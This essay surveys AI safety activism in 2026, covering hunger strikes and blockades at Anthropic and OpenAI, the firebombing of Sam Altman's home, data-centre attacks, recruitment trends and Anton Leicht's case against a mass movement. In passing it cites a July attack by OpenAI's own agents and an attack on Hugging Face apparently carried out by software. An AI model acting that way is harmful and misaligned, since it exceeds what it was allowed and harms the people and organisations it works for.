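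Elliot Callender, 22, began another hunger strike outside Anthropic in November 2026 to protest against recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. According to Tom's Hardware's *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*, he wanted Anthropic to stop work on it, lobby for a treaty between two countries and warn its users about the danger. He also asked Californians to phone the governor and request a legislative session on the subject. A second protester had joined him by the third day.

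Callender said he would stop if any one of eight conditions were met (TechSpot, *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day*, 2026). That gave Anthropic an easier way to end the strike than Reichstadter had offered, since the company could meet one condition by adding a warning, without waiting for its competitors. Callender was still fasting on 2 December, his tenth day, when Pho's *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (2026) described a gap between how urgent AI safety advocates consider the danger and how open they are to drastic measures.

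He told reporters that it would be bad press for Anthropic if he had to go beyond 40 days. He was probably right, but Anthropic had gone public at a valuation of $1.7 trillion a few days before he began, so it could withstand a lot of bad press.

### Blocking the doors

Stop AI's blockades are disruptive and often illegal. In August 2026 Wynd Kaufmyn went to jail for blocking the entrance to OpenAI's headquarters, apparently the first person jailed for direct action against AI. (Reichstadter had been in a San Francisco jail the previous December, but police had booked him there for allegedly defying a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI.)

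Protesters held two demonstrations at Anthropic's headquarters on 19 November, the company's first day on the stock exchange. At the first, former OpenAI and Anthropic researchers and local people called for more regulation. One speaker was Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI over its direction and now runs a non-profit that forecasts AI progress. Stop AI began the second at noon, and its members sat down in front of the doors. Police arrested and cited four people at the building owner's request, according to KTVU's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco*.

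A contrast effect depends on people noticing that a moderate group differs from a radical one. KTVU's report covered both protests as one story about public concern, though a viewer could still have told the groups apart. Activists under arrest and former insiders calling for regulation appeared within a minute or two of each other.

KTVU also quotes "Katja Grace of Berkeley" in its account of the second protest, apparently the same Katja Grace who leads the AI Impacts surveys. The report doesn't make clear whether she joined the blockade or only attended. AI risk advocates rely on her surveys to show what the field thinks, and an opponent could now describe them as the work of an activist. That would be a weak argument against the data, since people were invited to the survey without being told its topic, and many of the results are awkward for her side. But few members of the public will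 look at how she ran the survey, so most who hear the charge will have to decide whom to trust.

### The alarm at OpenAI

In November 2025 OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay inside after callers told police that Kirchner, Stop AI's co-founder, was threatening to go to the company's offices and murder people. He had disappeared, but no attack followed.

Kirchner's friends made the calls, according to Omni's *Motståndet mot AI växer*, a Swedish summary of a Wall Street Journal report. Shortly before, he had allegedly assaulted Matthew Hall, another leader of the group, during an argument in which Kirchner reportedly suggested giving up non-violence. Kirchner's whereabouts were still unknown in April.

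Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence. Stop AI later said it had removed Kirchner and Reichstadter from the group in 2025. The break with Reichstadter appeared incomplete a year later, when he spoke through a megaphone at the group's blockade of Anthropic and called himself a co-founder.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, 20, at OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly tried to break in and threatened to burn the building. Officers found a document naming other AI executives, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. These were allegations when the press reported them that month. Police also arrested two people within 48 hours over shots fired at the same house, but released them while the investigation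 continued. The two reportedly had no connection to Moreno-Gama.

Moreno-Gama had written online about extinction from AI. He had also posted 34 messages over two years on PauseAI's public chat server, including one that said it was time to "actually act". PauseAI said that none of the messages explicitly called for violence and that he had never been a member. Stop AI said he had joined its public forum, asked whether talking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when someone told him it would.

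If the allegations are true, he is more like Patrick White, who attacked the CDC, than like the French crop destroyers, who signed a charter and acted as a group. Neither organisation seems to have directed him or known his plans. But he had spent two years in a moderate group's chat room, which is a closer tie to such a group than investigators reported in White's case.

That connection hurt PauseAI immediately. Elmore was on her way to Washington for a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when the attack happened, and she faced questions about the suspect when she landed. She told Goldman she felt "really smeared". Fortune's headline described both PauseAI and Stop AI as "facing questions after the attack", although PauseAI had expelled Stop AI's founders for wanting to break the law.

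### Who gets the blame

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes a newsletter critical of AI alarm, blames the message that extinction is near. She argues that people who keep repeating it should not be surprised when an anxious young follower turns to violence, even if nobody told him to. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, warns against lumping together people who want regulation and people who want to destroy technology. He thinks ignoring public concern is more likely to push people on the margins towards violence.

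Weiss-Blatt's argument has some force, because someone who believes that a few executives are about to kill everyone has a stronger motive for violence than someone who thinks GM maize is unsafe. The best evidence against her is the climate movement. Transformer points out that if warnings of disaster reliably radicalised people, decades of them should have led to violence against oil executives, and they have not. Roger Hallam told the BBC that six billion people would die, and his followers blocked roads. The evidence on AI is one firebombing and one alleged threat, so it is too early to say whether fear of AI affects people differently.

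AI safety organisations have also distanced themselves from violent language by their own staff. The Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman, a podcast host, to lead its public engagement. It parted with him just over two weeks later, after clips emerged of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the companies' labs. He said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut the technology down. The Center had published the one-sentence statement on extinction that Hinton, Bengio and Altman signed, so it had more credibility to lose than a protest group.

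Outside the field, many people who commented on the attack were delighted. Transformer quotes Instagram and Reddit users who joked about it or asked how to contribute to bail. These people chose to post, so their comments don't show how common the feeling was. But the comments suggest that the attack repelled AI safety advocates more than it did some people who dislike AI companies for other reasons.

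To measure whether the attack changed trust in AI researchers, pollsters would need to have asked about that trust shortly before and shortly after 10 April. A later poll would be hard to interpret because the July attack by OpenAI's own agents gave people a much better reason to change their minds about AI.

The behaviour of company leaders is weaker but still informative evidence. In September, five months after the firebombing of his home, Altman publicly agreed with Dario Amodei's call to slow the development of the most advanced systems. The July incident is a far more likely reason for this than anything protesters did. Still, if the firebombing had discredited the case for caution in the industry, Altman would have been the obvious person to say so.

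### Data centres

Several other attacks in 2026 concerned data centres. In April an unknown attacker fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis politician and left a note opposing data centres. In September vandals smashed windows at Mila, a Canadian AI institute, and at a nearby software company in Montreal. Far-left and anarchist groups have also claimed responsibility for attacks on infrastructure in France and Germany, citing both the climate and AI.

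In November members of the Dutch group Geef Tegengas climbed the fence of a Microsoft data centre under construction in Amsterdam and clashed with police. One officer was slightly injured, according to Gândul's *Un centru de date AI aflat în construcție în Amsterdam*. A protester there gave as reasons the centre's use of water and energy, Microsoft's work for the Israeli army and American immigration authorities, and damage to the planet, but did not mention extinction by AI. A coalition against data centres, which includes branches of Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth, said it had neither instigated nor promoted direct action at the site.

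The arguments against data centres do not depend on what Hinton or Bengio believes, so violence over data centres should do little harm to AI researchers' credibility unless the public treats everyone who opposes AI as one movement. Elmore expects people to get better at telling the groups apart as they learn more about the subject, though headlines about an "AI resistance" have not helped so far.

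### Why people sign up

PauseAI's recruitment figures suggest that incidents involving AI bring in far more people than radical protest does. About 50 volunteers a week were signing up before the attack on Hugging Face, about 100 a week afterwards, and then 681 in the week Coxon warned that superintelligent AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

The first increase followed something software did and the second followed a resignation. Neither event was the work of a protest group. The second increase is harder to interpret because PauseAI protested in Paris, London and Berlin that week, and some of the 681 people may have joined because of those protests. But a protest by a group that size would have struggled to get much attention in an ordinary week.

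Direct action has also attracted plenty of attention. When a Pull the Plug member climbed onto a chair at a London AI conference and made a speech, the clip received 153,000 likes on Instagram. Pull the Plug still had only about 300 members in October, so very few of the people who liked the clip could have joined.

Local campaigns have grown for other reasons. Action to Protect Rural Scotland, a charity best known for defending green belt land, went from 400 to 4,000 supporters as developers planned at least 21 data centres in Scotland.

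Social Change Lab ran a trial with 3,467 British adults, published in March 2026, on which harms from AI move people to act. According to Transformer's report on the London march, autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. This suggests that groups that talk mainly about extinction may be opening with a weaker argument than they could. The trial compared messages, so it does not show whether a march or a blockade works better.

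### Is a popular movement a mistake?

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, made the fullest case against this activism in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025). He argues that AI safety has two assets, the credibility of its experts and a public that already favours regulation, and that an organised movement would put both at risk.

Leicht argues that a movement needs a simple demand that stays the same for years, but AI changes so quickly that a sensible rule can become obsolete in months. For example, he says a pause at the level of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, would already have been unworkable when he wrote. He expects an AI movement to get stuck on old demands or drift towards more popular causes, because nobody can see the risk of extinction fall in the way that road safety campaigners can see deaths fall and move on to their next demand.

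Leicht also thinks public support influences politicians less when it is organised. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws. He credits this partly to politicians' belief that the opposition was spontaneous. He argues that they could have dismissed it if they had traced it to groups with wealthy backers. He says Trump administration officials were already watching who funded AI safety work and discounting advice from groups linked to major donors. The investor Marc Andreessen has since called efforts to publicise AI risk "propaganda" paid for with "unaccountable dark money".

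Leicht accepts that radical groups can help moderates, but only if the public sees them as clearly separate, and he doubts this is possible when both share donors. PauseAI's funding supports this doubt. Its largest single funder, the Future of Life Institute, also published the call for a ban on superintelligence that Hinton and Bengio signed, so an opponent can connect the most respected experts to street protest through one donor. Leicht would prefer narrow groups with their own constituencies, such as artists worried about copyright.

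The organisers reply that experts have already tried persuasion without public pressure and achieved little. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* recounts how safety advocates helped shape President Biden's 2023 order on AI and the EU's AI Act. Trump revoked the order, and the EU moved to weaken and delay its law. Meanwhile, Leading the Future, a network of political funds backed by AI investors and executives, has reported raising more than $75 million.

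Alex McCoy, who works for the advocacy group Humans First, argues that AI safety will never match the industry's money and influence "unless it is allied to constituencies who can lend their power together". He says Congress will pass something on AI in any case, and organised groups will shape it. Some researchers have come to a similar view. Jeffrey Ladish, who founded Palisade Research, thinks the field now has plenty of findings and needs people to explain them to the public, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

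In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), published nine days before the blockade of Anthropic, Katja Grace answers Leicht's worry about bad policy more directly. She argues that involving the public is not very dangerous, because badly designed rules would usually slow AI down by accident, and she thinks far too little regulation would be much worse than too much. This is a good reply if extinction is as likely as she fears, but someone who puts the chance at one in ten thousand would see an accidental slowdown as a serious drawback.

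Both sides think the public already supports more regulation, but they disagree about whether politicians take that support more or less seriously once someone has organised it. Leicht's argument seems too strong as a general rule, since trade unions and churches organise their members openly and politicians still seek their support. It applies better to a small group with one large donor than to a movement funded by its many members.

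His forecast has proved partly right after a year of protest. Marchers brought other causes with them, although Stop the AI Race still directed its main demand at the companies. There is less sign that expert credibility has suffered as he feared. OpenAI's chief scientist put his name to a paper with Hinton and Bengio even after the firebombing and several blockades, and he could easily have declined if association with them had become embarrassing.

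### Allies inside the companies

The campaign against GM crops gives AI protesters some reason for hope. It was fairly small and faced rich companies, yet Europe stopped approving new GM crops for several years. But the tactics that worked on GM food are hard to use against AI companies. Supermarkets wanted to keep their customers, so shoppers could put pressure on them by buying something else. AI is built into so many products that a boycott would be hard to organise, and the leading companies are spending heavily in the hope of profits years away.

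Sabotage is probably the tactic that would work least well for the AI movement. French activists were able to drive Limagrain's trials out of the country because each trial was a modest investment in an open field. AI companies can afford far more security, and governments treat their equipment as a strategic asset, so a crackdown would be likely and few people would object to it. Violence could also drive away potential supporters while the movement is still young.

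The largest difference is that GM protesters had almost no sympathizers at Monsanto, while people who fear AI work throughout the companies that build it. Some have resigned in public, and others signed the July open letter calling for slower development. These employees know things outsiders cannot find out, and they may be able to change a company's decisions from within. A protester who blocks the door or tells them to quit risks losing their support.

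It is hard to tell how large that risk is. Former employees spoke outside Anthropic about an hour before the blockade there, so the prospect of being near Stop AI did not keep them away. But they had already left their jobs. A current Anthropic employee who agrees with the protesters has more to lose by saying so, particularly after a threat or an attack has frightened colleagues.
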